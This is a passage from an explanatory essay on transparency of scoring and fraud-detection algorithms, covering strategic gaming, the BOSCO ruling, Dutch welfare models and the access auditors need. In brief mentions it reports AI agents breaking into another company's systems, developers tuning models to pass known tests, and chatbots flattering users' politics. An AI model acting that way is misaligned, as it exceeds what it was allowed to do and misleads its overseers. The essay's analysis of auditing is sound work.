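People can game a rule by making a real change, if the change doesn't affect the outcome the rule is meant to predict. Suppose people who stay at one address repay more often only because they tend to have secure jobs. Someone who turns down a better flat to protect her score will truthfully report more years at her address, but her job will be no more secure and she will be no more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) concludes that a decision-maker can't design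 a rule that rewards improvement without working out what causes the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) applies the same idea to advice, and recommends changes that would improve the person's real prospects as well as the model's prediction.

Fraudsters are a separate problem. Someone who applies under a stolen identity never means to repay and will work to look like a good customer. Knowing the formula might help him, but the lender's main defence is to check his documents, which works just as well if the formula is public.

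Ana is doing none of these things when she has the false entry removed. Her score rises by 15 points because it has become more accurate.

### When gaming pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) set out the standard model of gaming in *Strategic Classification*. The lender moves first and publishes its rule. An applicant with true features *x* then decides whether to present altered features *x′*. Let *V* be what the loan is worth to her and *c*(*x*, *x′*) what the alteration costs her. If the rule refuses *x*, she looks for the cheapest *x′* that it accepts, and she switches if

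*c*(*x*, *x′*) < *V*

Her chance of repaying stays the same. The lender wants a rule that still separates good payers from bad ones after everyone has responded to it. For one family of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can efficiently find a rule that performs nearly as well as the best possible rule.

Ben is 11 points short, and the cost of faking them depends on the feature:

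| Feature | Change needed | How Ben might fake it | What stands in his way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,500 euros more | Forge a payslip | Tax records, and the risk of prosecution |
| Debts | About 3,670 euros less | Leave out a private loan | Credit bureau records, which don't cover loans from relatives |
| Years at address | 2.75 years more | Give an earlier moving date | Nothing, unless the lender asks for proof |
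| Missed payments | One fewer | He can't | The lender gets this from its own or a bureau's records |

If the loan is worth 1,000 euros to Ben, forging a payslip probably isn't worth the risk, but he could give a false moving date with almost no effort or risk. Most of this formula's exposure to gaming therefore comes from the moving date.

The lender could respond by raising its threshold. If everyone can add 12 points by lying, a threshold of 62 will accept exactly the people whose true score is at least 50, provided they all do so. Ana's true score is 54, so she will be refused if she tells the truth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) finds that this burden on qualified people can fall hardest on groups for whom changing their features is harder.

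Asking for proof of address would be fairer to Ana, but proof can cost money. The man who disputed his address record with SCHUFA would have had to pay for the certificate. The lender could also drop the feature and accept slightly worse predictions.

### Three premises for secrecy

A decision-maker that wants to keep its rule secret because of gaming needs three premises:

1. People can cheaply change a feature without changing the truth behind it.
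2. Disclosure tells them something useful that they didn't already know.
3. The harm from gaming outweighs the value of the challenges that disclosure makes possible.

All three can hold for one feature and fail for the next, so they rarely justify keeping a whole model secret.

Bambauer and Zarsky take the threat of gaming seriously in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). Algorithms use proxies to estimate qualities that are hard to measure, people change their behaviour to get a better result, and decision-makers then adjust the algorithm. But Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a system in fewer situations than decision-makers tend to assume, even if they know all the proxies. Ben can't edit a bureau's record of his payments or change his age. Where a feature is closely tied to the quality it measures, people may be able to change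 the feature only by improving that quality.

Whether people learn anything new from a disclosure depends on how detailed it is. Everyone knows that missed payments count against a borrower. But Ben doesn't know how many points a year at an address is worth or where the threshold lies. If he knew both, he could work out exactly how big a lie he needs. He could learn neither from Ana's own record. A counterfactual letter falls in between. If Ben is told that 2.75 more years at his address would have been enough, he also learns which lie to tell. A lender might reasonably prefer to mention features it can verify, but then an applicant whose moving date it had recorded wrongly might never learn that the date mattered, unless she also saw her file.

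Secrecy doesn't stop people from guessing the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who try to work out a hidden rule from other people's results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error a lender suffers by hiding its rule, and gives a condition under which hiding the rule does increase error, so the lender would do better to publish. A lender can predict how people will respond to a published rule and allow for it, but when the rule is hidden, people respond to their own mistaken guesses, which are harder to predict. Guessing is also easier for a loan broker with hundreds of clients than for a single applicant like Ana, so secrecy favours people who can pay for advice.

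Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision-maker's interest in secrecy can differ from society's. Suppose a lender discloses its weights. A hundred unqualified applicants then lie successfully, costing the lender an average of 500 euros each. Eighty people it had wrongly refused also get loans, each worth 1,000 euros to the borrower and 300 euros in profit to the lender. The lender loses 50,000 euros and gains 24,000, so it would rather have kept the weights secret. But the wrongly refused applicants gain 80,000, so disclosure did more good than harm overall. With other numbers, secrecy could be better overall, but the lender has little reason to count the applicants' gains in either case.

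Not all gaming is harmful. Bambauer and Zarsky find that it has mixed effects on accuracy, fairness between groups, efficiency and personal autonomy. If a tenant who always pays on time but moves every two years overstated her time at an address, she would be lying, but her score would be more accurate.

### BOSCO

In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court considered a demand for the source code of BOSCO, a government program that decides who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for poor and vulnerable households. A 2017 decree set the discount at 35%, or 50% for the most vulnerable. An applicant gives her details to an electricity company, which enters them into BOSCO on the ministry's website. The program checks them against official databases and reports that she meets the requirements, that she doesn't, or that it can't determine whether she does.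 It gives no reason when it finds that she doesn't qualify, and the company has to follow the result.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, took dozens of calls from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes one caller, a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. She was entitled to the discount as a widowed pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO turned her down. Civio also found that BOSCO required large families to give consent that the regulations didn't call for.

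Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might have qualified were receiving the discount. FSFE puts it at nearly 1.5 million out of an estimated 4.5 million. Neither pair of figures measures BOSCO's errors, because Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals.

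In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry didn't reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property.

The ministry handed over two documents. One described what the program did and how, and the other listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each. Civio says it discovered from these documents, without seeing the code, that BOSCO was turning down eligible people, and it worked with the authorities to reduce the problem.

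Civio wanted to search the code for more errors, but it lost in court in 2021 and on appeal in 2024. The first court thought the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. Both courts added that the regulations determine whether a refusal is lawful, whatever software the ministry uses. A person who disagreed with a refusal could show that she met the published requirements.

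### How the court weighed the objections

On 11 September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. Spanish law allows an authority to withhold information to protect certain interests, but only if this is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The court mainly criticised the appeal ruling for listing risks without weighing them against the reasons for disclosure.

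Civio had argued that the code was in effect a regulation, since it decided who got the discount, and that regulations have no copyright. The court disagreed and held that BOSCO is a computer program protected by copyright. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment, which matters much less when a public authority has written a program to carry out its own duties. If the ministry feared unauthorised use, it could forbid Civio to distribute the code or ask it to sign a confidentiality agreement.

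More evidence supported the security objection. The head of the technical unit warned that an attacker could study the code and find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker might then reach applicants' incomes, or records of their disabilities or of violence against them. The attacker might also alter data, break into other government databases, use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or impersonate the ministry in a scam. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

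The court accepted this as a finding of fact, but the word "any" undermined the objection. If a risk common to all software justified secrecy, no one could ever obtain source code, and the legislators had created no such blanket exception. The court also thought openness could improve security, because officials would take more care and outsiders could spot flaws early. It mentioned Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the Spanish government had published. The risks in BOSCO's case were poorly specified and confined to one narrow task, whereas an error in the program could be repeated across many applications from people in need.

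This reasoning is persuasive against a general fear of hackers, but if the ministry had found a particular flaw that it couldn't yet fix, it would have had a good reason to delay handing over the affected part. The case for secrecy may also be stronger now than when the experts wrote their reports, because AI systems have become much better at finding flaws in software. But the ministry can use the same systems to help find and fix flaws before hackers do.

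The government's remaining objections also failed. One concerned personal data, but the code contains none about applicants. The appeal court had also cited the state's inspection work, its economic policy and the confidentiality of its decision-making. The Supreme Court rejected all three grounds because the appeal court had given no reasons for them.

Gaming hardly featured in the case, which makes sense because a published decree already set out who qualified and BOSCO checked applicants against official records. A would-be cheat had little to learn from the code, so the argument for secrecy would have failed on its second premise. The judgment also contains no mention of anyone using the two documents to cheat.

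The court went beyond those documents because a description of a program can't prove that the program does what the description says. It also stressed that BOSCO gave refused applicants no reasons and that no independent authority supervised such systems. If applicants had received reasons and an independent authority had supervised the system, the case for releasing the code might have been weaker.

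### After the ruling

Civio reported that the ministry still hadn't handed over the code at the end of 2025, and made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. There is no public sign that the ministry has handed it over since, and the timeline in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* ends with the judgment. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported in August that Civio was preparing to use the judgment in new requests, including some about algorithms in social security and the public employment services.

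The ruling has had effects elsewhere, or at least reflects a wider change. The transparency council had already begun to favour access to public algorithms before the Supreme Court ruled, and it withdrew from the case instead of defending its original decision. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, adds that Spain's data protection authority penalised the ministry for breaking the rules on automated decisions. She also reports that legal scholars disagree about the judgment, with one calling it a milestone and another much ado about nothing.

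The sceptic has a point about refused applicants. In El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, Susana de la Sierra Morón stresses that the case was not a review of anyone's individual refusal. A person who thinks BOSCO made a mistake in her case has to use the consumer complaints procedure. One sentence saying which requirement BOSCO had recorded her as failing would have helped the widow more than the source code. But Civio can use the code to look for mistakes that affect thousands of people, most of whom will never complain.

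### Choosing whom to investigate

The argument for secrecy is stronger when an agency uses a model to detect fraud. Suppose a benefits agency checks every claim for rent above 900 euros. Once cheats know this, they will claim 890. They are already willing to lie, so the threshold may be all they need to know to avoid a check. Secrecy also harms the person under investigation less than it would harm Ana, because selection for a check isn't yet a refusal. If the agency later cuts that person's benefits, they can demand reasons for the cut without knowing why they were selected for a check.

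But an investigation can still be intrusive for the claimant, and if a model keeps selecting people from one group, none of them can discover the pattern from their own case. The agency could check some claims at random. Cheats would then risk being caught even if they knew the model's selection rule, and the agency would learn how common fraud is among people the model doesn't select.

The Dutch government kept too much secret about System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked data from many public bodies and flagged people for possible investigation over benefits, taxes or labour law. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court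 accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque to check, partly because the government hadn't given the judges enough information to verify its account of how SyRI worked.

The ruling struck down SyRI's legal basis without making the model public, so we can't tell from it whether people would have gamed the model. But the case does show that the argument for secrecy is much weaker when a government also keeps information from the court, because a judge can read the indicators in private without helping claimants adjust their claims to avoid detection.

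France released more. FSFE notes that the country's Digital Republic Law of 2016 requires the state to release source code in some circumstances. The CNAF, the national family benefits fund, gives each household a risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code for two versions of the scoring algorithm used between 2010 and 2018, and published it in 2023. The fund withheld the version then in use, arguing that releasing it would help fraudsters.

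The group's analysis showed that a low income, unemployment and receipt of minimum income support all raised a household's score. A family can't easily escape poverty to lower its score, and one that hid its unemployment might lose the benefits it was claiming. The gaming argument is therefore weak for these features, though it may hold for others that people report themselves. The score was also meant to predict overpayments, many of which come from honest mistakes, and people have no reason to hide mistakes they don't know they have made.

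Releasing only old versions is a sensible compromise if the new ones differ enough. Outsiders can see what kinds of features the fund has used and whom they disadvantage, and people who want to cheat learn only weights that no longer apply. No gaming of the French score has come to light since the release, but this is weak evidence because the fund had already replaced both versions.

One British dispute was about whether a tax authority had to admit to using AI at all. Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, asked HM Revenue and Customs about its use of AI to check claims for research and development tax relief. The authority refused, saying that an answer could harm tax collection, and the Information Commissioner agreed. In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal ordered the authority to confirm or deny that it held the information. Doing so would probably not help anyone cheat, because claimants who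 knew that software might read their claims still wouldn't know what it looks for.

The Department for Work and Pensions made a more debatable choice about a model that flags possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. A fairness analysis it released in 2024 to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, showed that the model flagged some groups disproportionately often, but the department withheld the ages and nationalities affected. A cheat might conceivably recruit accomplices from the groups the model flags least, but an ordinary claimant can't change her age or nationality to avoid a check. Without those details, she also can't tell whether she belongs to a group the model treats unfairly.

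## How much access auditors need

An auditor can compare many cases to check whether a model treats one group worse than another, which no single file can show. She can also look for faults that nobody would report, such as loans that a lender wrongly granted. She couldn't tell from Ana's file that the missed payment is false, but she could check 500 such entries against borrowers' bank statements and estimate how many are false. These tasks need different kinds of access, and a lender will usually want to give as little as it can.

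### Use without possession

A lender can let an auditor use its model without handing it over. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting around those limits by altering the system or building another one. Ana's lender could give an auditor an account for running 2,000 test files on the lender's own servers. It could log the tests and close the account when they are finished.

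Shevlane argues that developers can't make powerful general-purpose models safe just by choosing which information to publish. Developers can't take information back, recipients pass it on, and information that enables good uses tends to enable bad ones too. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, users either couldn't run it or found a substitute online and had a fully working chatbot.

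The first two points apply equally to a lender that emails its model to an auditor. The third matters less, because an auditor often wants a fact about the model, such as how many tenants it refuses, and Shevlane accepts that selective disclosure works well for facts. Reproduction controls also do little to protect a formula as short as the one Ana's lender uses, because an auditor can work it out from five exact scores, so the lender has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

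Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, look for the least access researchers need for their work. They sort access to language models into five categories: getting outputs, training the model further, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and background information such as the training data. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Outputs alone were enough for many evaluations of a model's behavior, but research into the reasons for that behavior often required access to its internals.

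Missing background information also led to mistakes. One researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed a particular kind of training, and later learned that the developer hadn't used it. Bucknall and Trager recommend an interface for trusted researchers that would keep old versions of a model available. An auditor of a lender also needs access to old versions, because the model may change halfway through her test.

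For a model that decides about people, the levels look roughly like this:

| What the auditor gets | What she can settle | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on files she chooses | Whether acceptance rates differ between groups, and whether changing a feature changes a decision | With enough answers, a copy of the model |
| Exact scores | Effects too small to change a decision | A copy from far fewer answers |
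| Explanations | Whether a simple model uses a suspect feature | The relative weights, and sometimes training records |
| Parameters | What the model calculates for any input, if it is simple enough to read | The whole model |
| Training data | Whether the data left out a group or contained biased past decisions | Past customers' records |
| Outcomes of past decisions, by group | Whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group | People in small groups |
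| Documents | Why the decision-maker chose its features and threshold, and which tests it ran | Business plans and known weaknesses |

Debates about access focus more on parameters than on outcomes, but the Dutch cases below suggest that outcomes matter more for fairness.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an auditor wants to measure the difference between a lender's acceptance rates for tenants and homeowners. She draws *n* of each at random from recent applicants and runs their files through the model. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of her estimate is

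√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The error is largest when both rates are 50%, which makes it √(0.5/*n*). To be within 5 percentage points, she needs 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*) = 0.05, so

*n* = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 768 per group

If the lender accepts 60% of tenants and 80% of homeowners, a sample of about 615 per group is enough. The required sample grows quickly with precision. To be within 1 point in the worst case, the auditor needs about 19,200 per group.

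*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) also counts the sample separately for each group, since extra homeowners can't make up for too few tenants. If only one applicant in 20 is a tenant, the auditor would have to draw about 15,400 applicants at random to get 768 tenants. Drawing from each group separately takes far fewer applicants, but the auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many lenders don't record ethnicity, so an auditor with plenty of access to the model may still be unable to sort its decisions by ethnic group.

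An auditor who measures a gap to within 5 points can't always tell whether it is lawful. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) imagine a regulator that tolerates a gap of up to 5 points. Their auditor checks the evidence after each of the model's answers and stops when the evidence clearly favours one verdict, or after 4,000 answers. They tested this on models that predict whether people have high incomes, using three kinds of output: decisions, probabilities, and logits, the raw values a model converts into probabilities.

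| True gap in positive decisions between men and women | Decisions | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points | 2,349 answers | 2,157 | 708 |
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Large violations are therefore easy to catch with decisions alone. Logits saved a lot of work in the harder case, but the audits that used probabilities or logits compared group averages, which isn't quite what the regulator's rule covers. If half the tenants score 40 and half score 60 while every homeowner scores 50, both groups average 50. At a threshold of 50, the lender would accept all the homeowners but only half the tenants.

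Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared only people who actually had high incomes, much as an auditor might compare only borrowers who would repay. Two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points on this measure, both over the limit. When the audits used only the models' decisions, 80% and 70% of them ended without a verdict, and richer outputs did not consistently help. A law that sets a limit therefore has to specify who bears the risk when an audit is inconclusive.

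### Choosing the questions

Instead of sampling at random, an auditor can use what she knows about the model to choose her questions. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that she knows what the population looks like and the model's general type, for example that it adds up weighted features. After each answer, she keeps only the models that fit all the answers so far and works out the largest and smallest gap among them. She then asks about the file that should narrow this range the most. When the range is no wider than 10 points, she reports the midpoint, which can't be off by more than 5 points.

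Finding the ideal sequence of questions takes an impractical amount of computing, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster method that comes reasonably close. For linear models whose features follow bell curves, they prove that the number of questions needed is on the order of

min(*d*, 1/ε²)

where *d* is the number of features and ε is the error the auditor will accept. (This ignores constants and logarithms.) With ε = 0.05, the second term is 400. An auditor who faces four features should choose her questions carefully, but one who faces 1,000 can sample at random, because no method would do much better.

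Carefully chosen questions can also guard against a company that changes its model after the audit. If the auditor samples 400 of a group's 800 members and the model is flexible enough, the company can keep those 400 decisions and reverse the rest, which could move the group's acceptance rate by as much as 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang's method can rule this out, but in the worst case the auditor has to ask about a large share of the population. Requiring the company to keep the audited version and report any change would usually be easier, provided someone can check that it complies.

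An auditor may only want to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as the applicant's district. She could submit pairs of files that differ only in the district and see whether any pair gets two different decisions. If the district changes the decision in at least 1% of pairs, 299 random pairs will reveal it with 95% probability. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that for a linear model, a single counterfactual, the nearest file that gets the opposite decision, is enough. It differs from the original file in every feature with a nonzero weight, so if the district is the same in both, its weight is zero.

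The lender reveals most of its formula to provide this one yes-or-no answer, just as it would by sending the counterfactual to a rival. Other explanations help less. In the worst case, Anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves, and for a decision tree the auditor may need about as many questions as the tree has branching points. Both did better in experiments. All these results assume the lender answers truthfully.

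Newer methods try to use fewer answers from the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the idea of a narrowing range to language models. An imitation of the audited model became reliable only after 500 to 750 answers, so the method uses it only to rank possible questions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) measures the burden of an audit by how many individual predictions it exposes, because outsiders could use them to copy the model.

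A few well-chosen questions can reveal as much as many random ones, so a lender that wants to protect its formula should care more about who the auditor is and what duties she has than about how many questions she asks.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the audit finds that the lender refuses 40% of tenants and 20% of homeowners. The auditor can learn something about the cause from the system's answers alone. If she gives every applicant the same number of years at their address and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, most of the gap comes through that feature.

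She still won't know why the feature has so much weight. One lender might have found that long residence predicts repayment equally well for tenants and homeowners. Another might have trained its model almost entirely on homeowners and never checked whether the pattern holds for tenants. If both ended up with the same formula, their models would return the same output for every query, so she couldn't tell them apart by querying them. Yadav and colleagues call a property "testable" when any two models with identical outputs must share it. A gap in acceptance rates is testable in this sense, but the origin of a weight isn't, so the auditor needs training data and documents to learn it.

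Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make a broader case for going beyond answers:

- A complex model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try, so tests can miss rare failures.
- An outsider can't study the parts of a system separately. If a lender has a blocklist that rejects some people before the model sees their files, the auditor sees only refusals.
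- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Explanations that use only inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much faster than guessing. She may also find evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If the auditor finds no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal representations, that is better evidence against such flattery than any number of test conversations. Casper and colleagues add that these methods are still imperfect.

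The strength of this argument depends on the model and the question. An auditor can recover the formula Ana's lender uses from five scores, so seeing the parameters would add nothing, though documents and data would still help. Even with a neural network, access to internals may not help much if the auditor only wants to measure a gap. For *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and had another network estimate each one's gap. When the estimating network was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, while access to internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Access to internals helped much more when the task was to detect false answers.

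The classifiers were artificial and had only five features, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real lender. But the result suggests that if a company refuses to reveal its model's internals, it could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, and she might lose very little by accepting.

### Can a company open up without leaking?

Companies object that deeper access puts their secrets at risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, partly because it carries less of this risk, and calls for any deeper access to be justified. Casper and colleagues reply that companies can safely give deeper access in three ways.

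An auditor can run her analysis on the company's servers and receive the results without being able to download the model's parameters. She could also develop her tests on a mock model with mock data, then send them to the company to run on the real ones. The company needs to design the interface carefully, since some results that look harmless would let her reconstruct the parameters.

The company can also have auditors work on its premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Legal duties are the third safeguard. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think auditors might pose less danger than a company's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

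These safeguards should be enough for a credit model, which is worth much less to a thief than a leading language model. Ideally, though, neither side would have to trust the other with its secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a demonstration in which a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, kept both the test and a small language model confidential. The technique is still too inefficient for the largest models.

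Working on site doesn't guarantee a thorough audit, however, because the company can still limit what auditors investigate and report. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

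### Rotterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 items of data, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city paused it in 2021. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, so hardly anyone could have contested being flagged.

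Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years seeking access to systems like this one, making more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam supplied its code, a list of variables, performance reports and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the file used to generate the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The journalists restricted access to the data and decided to delete it after publication.

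They tested the effect of each variable by making two copies of the data. To test gender, for example, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, then compared the scores. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, and people with money problems or poor Dutch, among others. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at detecting fraud. The code also included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city admitted it had never used that test.

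Most of the findings about groups required only scores for realistic files, so the city could have let outsiders get those scores without handing over the model. The journalists also ran their tests on invented records that resembled the real ones, so the city could have protected residents' privacy as well. But nobody could have found the unused test by running files through the model and looking at the scores.

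Even with this access, the journalists could not tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. They could show that women got higher scores, but Rotterdam withheld data on how often investigators had found violations in each group.

### Amsterdam

Amsterdam supplied that missing piece for Smart Check, a model that used 15 features to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city couldn't legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version, after experts had checked its choices:

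| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Nothing to investigate, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth shows that the model was wrong more often when it flagged a Dutch person. If an agency releases only one such figure, it can choose the one that looks best. Amsterdam chose the second measure as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

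The city then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared in tests. But when it used the new model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22% more often than men. Auditors who saw only the test results would have missed this. The city abandoned the project that November.

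The arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but it was slow and relied on the city's honesty. Amsterdam also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier figures exactly. The totals largely matched internal reports, and the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but they couldn't recalculate them from the records.

### New York

Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers who use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex and ethnic group, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. That is below the four-fifths minimum traditionally used as a rule of thumb in the United States, but the city's law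 sets no minimum.

Such an audit needs little more than selection records, so it exposes almost nothing about the tool. But it can't show why women do worse or whether the tool picks good employees. The bigger problem has been getting employers to publish anything. When Lucas Wright and other researchers checked 391 employers for a paper published in 2024, they found only 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders couldn't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

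The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

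Better phone lines for complaints would help, but a rejected candidate usually doesn't know that a tool was involved, let alone that it favours another group. If audits are meant to find faults that individuals can't see, it makes little sense to wait for them to complain before auditing.

### What researchers can demand

Outsiders gained access to the Dutch models through freedom-of-information laws, but these laws generally cover only public bodies. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include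 harm to fundamental rights, or the platform's efforts to reduce those risks.

A platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and allow secure environments where researchers can analyse data without taking it away. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

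Regulators will have stronger powers over credit models from December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to those models. They will be able to demand documents and training data, but they can get source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. This is close to the idea of minimal sufficient access.

None of this gives an independent researcher a right to test Ana's lender. American researchers have a little more freedom to test websites from outside, because a federal court held in 2020 that breaking a site's terms of service to study discrimination isn't in itself a computer crime. In Europe, people can request their own records under the GDPR and pool them. The German campaign OpenSCHUFA collected more than 2,000 credit reports from volunteers this way in 2018. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and people with a grievance are more likely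 to take part. Even 768 tenants and 768 homeowners recruited this way wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how differently a lender treats the two groups.

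## Checking that the disclosed reasons are the real ones

Pooling records can also help show that a lender lied about its reasons. Two people's cases may be enough, since an invented reason that fits one case may not fit the next.

When the lender mentions Ana's income and leaves out the missed payment, it is picking convenient facts, which is different from lying. An explanation is false if the reason it gives didn't produce the decision. CK could tell something was wrong because her very good rating contradicted the refusal. She would have found it much harder to notice a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal.

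### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he gives each person a reason they are likely to accept. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do the same automatically:

1. It runs an applicant's data through its real model, which uses a factor it wants to hide, and gets a decision.
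2. It makes up another model that ignores the hidden factor but reaches the same decision about this applicant.
3. It sends her the real decision with an explanation of the made-up model.

The applicant can check that the reason matches her own circumstances and would lead to the decision she received, but an invented reason passes both checks. She can't check whether the company applies the same reason to everyone else, so one decision and one reason aren't enough for her to tell an honest company from a dishonest one. A dishonest company can also easily find a rule that fits. Every possible rule that refuses her has an opposite that accepts her, so half of all the rules that use only permitted factors would give the decision she received.

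Even a complete formula proves little if the lender can write a new one for each applicant. Suppose Ana's lender has corrected her file, which brings her score to 54, but secretly takes 10 points from everyone in her district. Her real score is 44, below the threshold of 50, so the lender refuses her again. To hide the deduction, it sends her a formula that leaves it out and gives the threshold as 60. Ana calculates her score as 54, which is below 60, so the refusal looks correct to her.

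Ana then meets Dora, who has the same income, debts and years at her address, has never missed a payment, and lives in another district. The lender accepted Dora. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an "incoherent pair", because they match on every factor the company admits to using but got different decisions. If a hidden factor ever changes a decision, at least one such pair of possible applicants must exist.

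Ana can contradict a threshold of 60 by finding anyone the lender accepted with a score between 50 and 59, even if that person differs from her in other ways. If the lender had told her only that her debts were too high, she would have needed to find someone much more like herself, so a precise lie is easier to expose than a vague one. The contradiction is a good enough reason to demand a review, but it doesn't prove that her district was the cause. The lender may have changed its threshold between the two applications, or a loan officer may have made an exception for Dora.

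### Looking for contradictions

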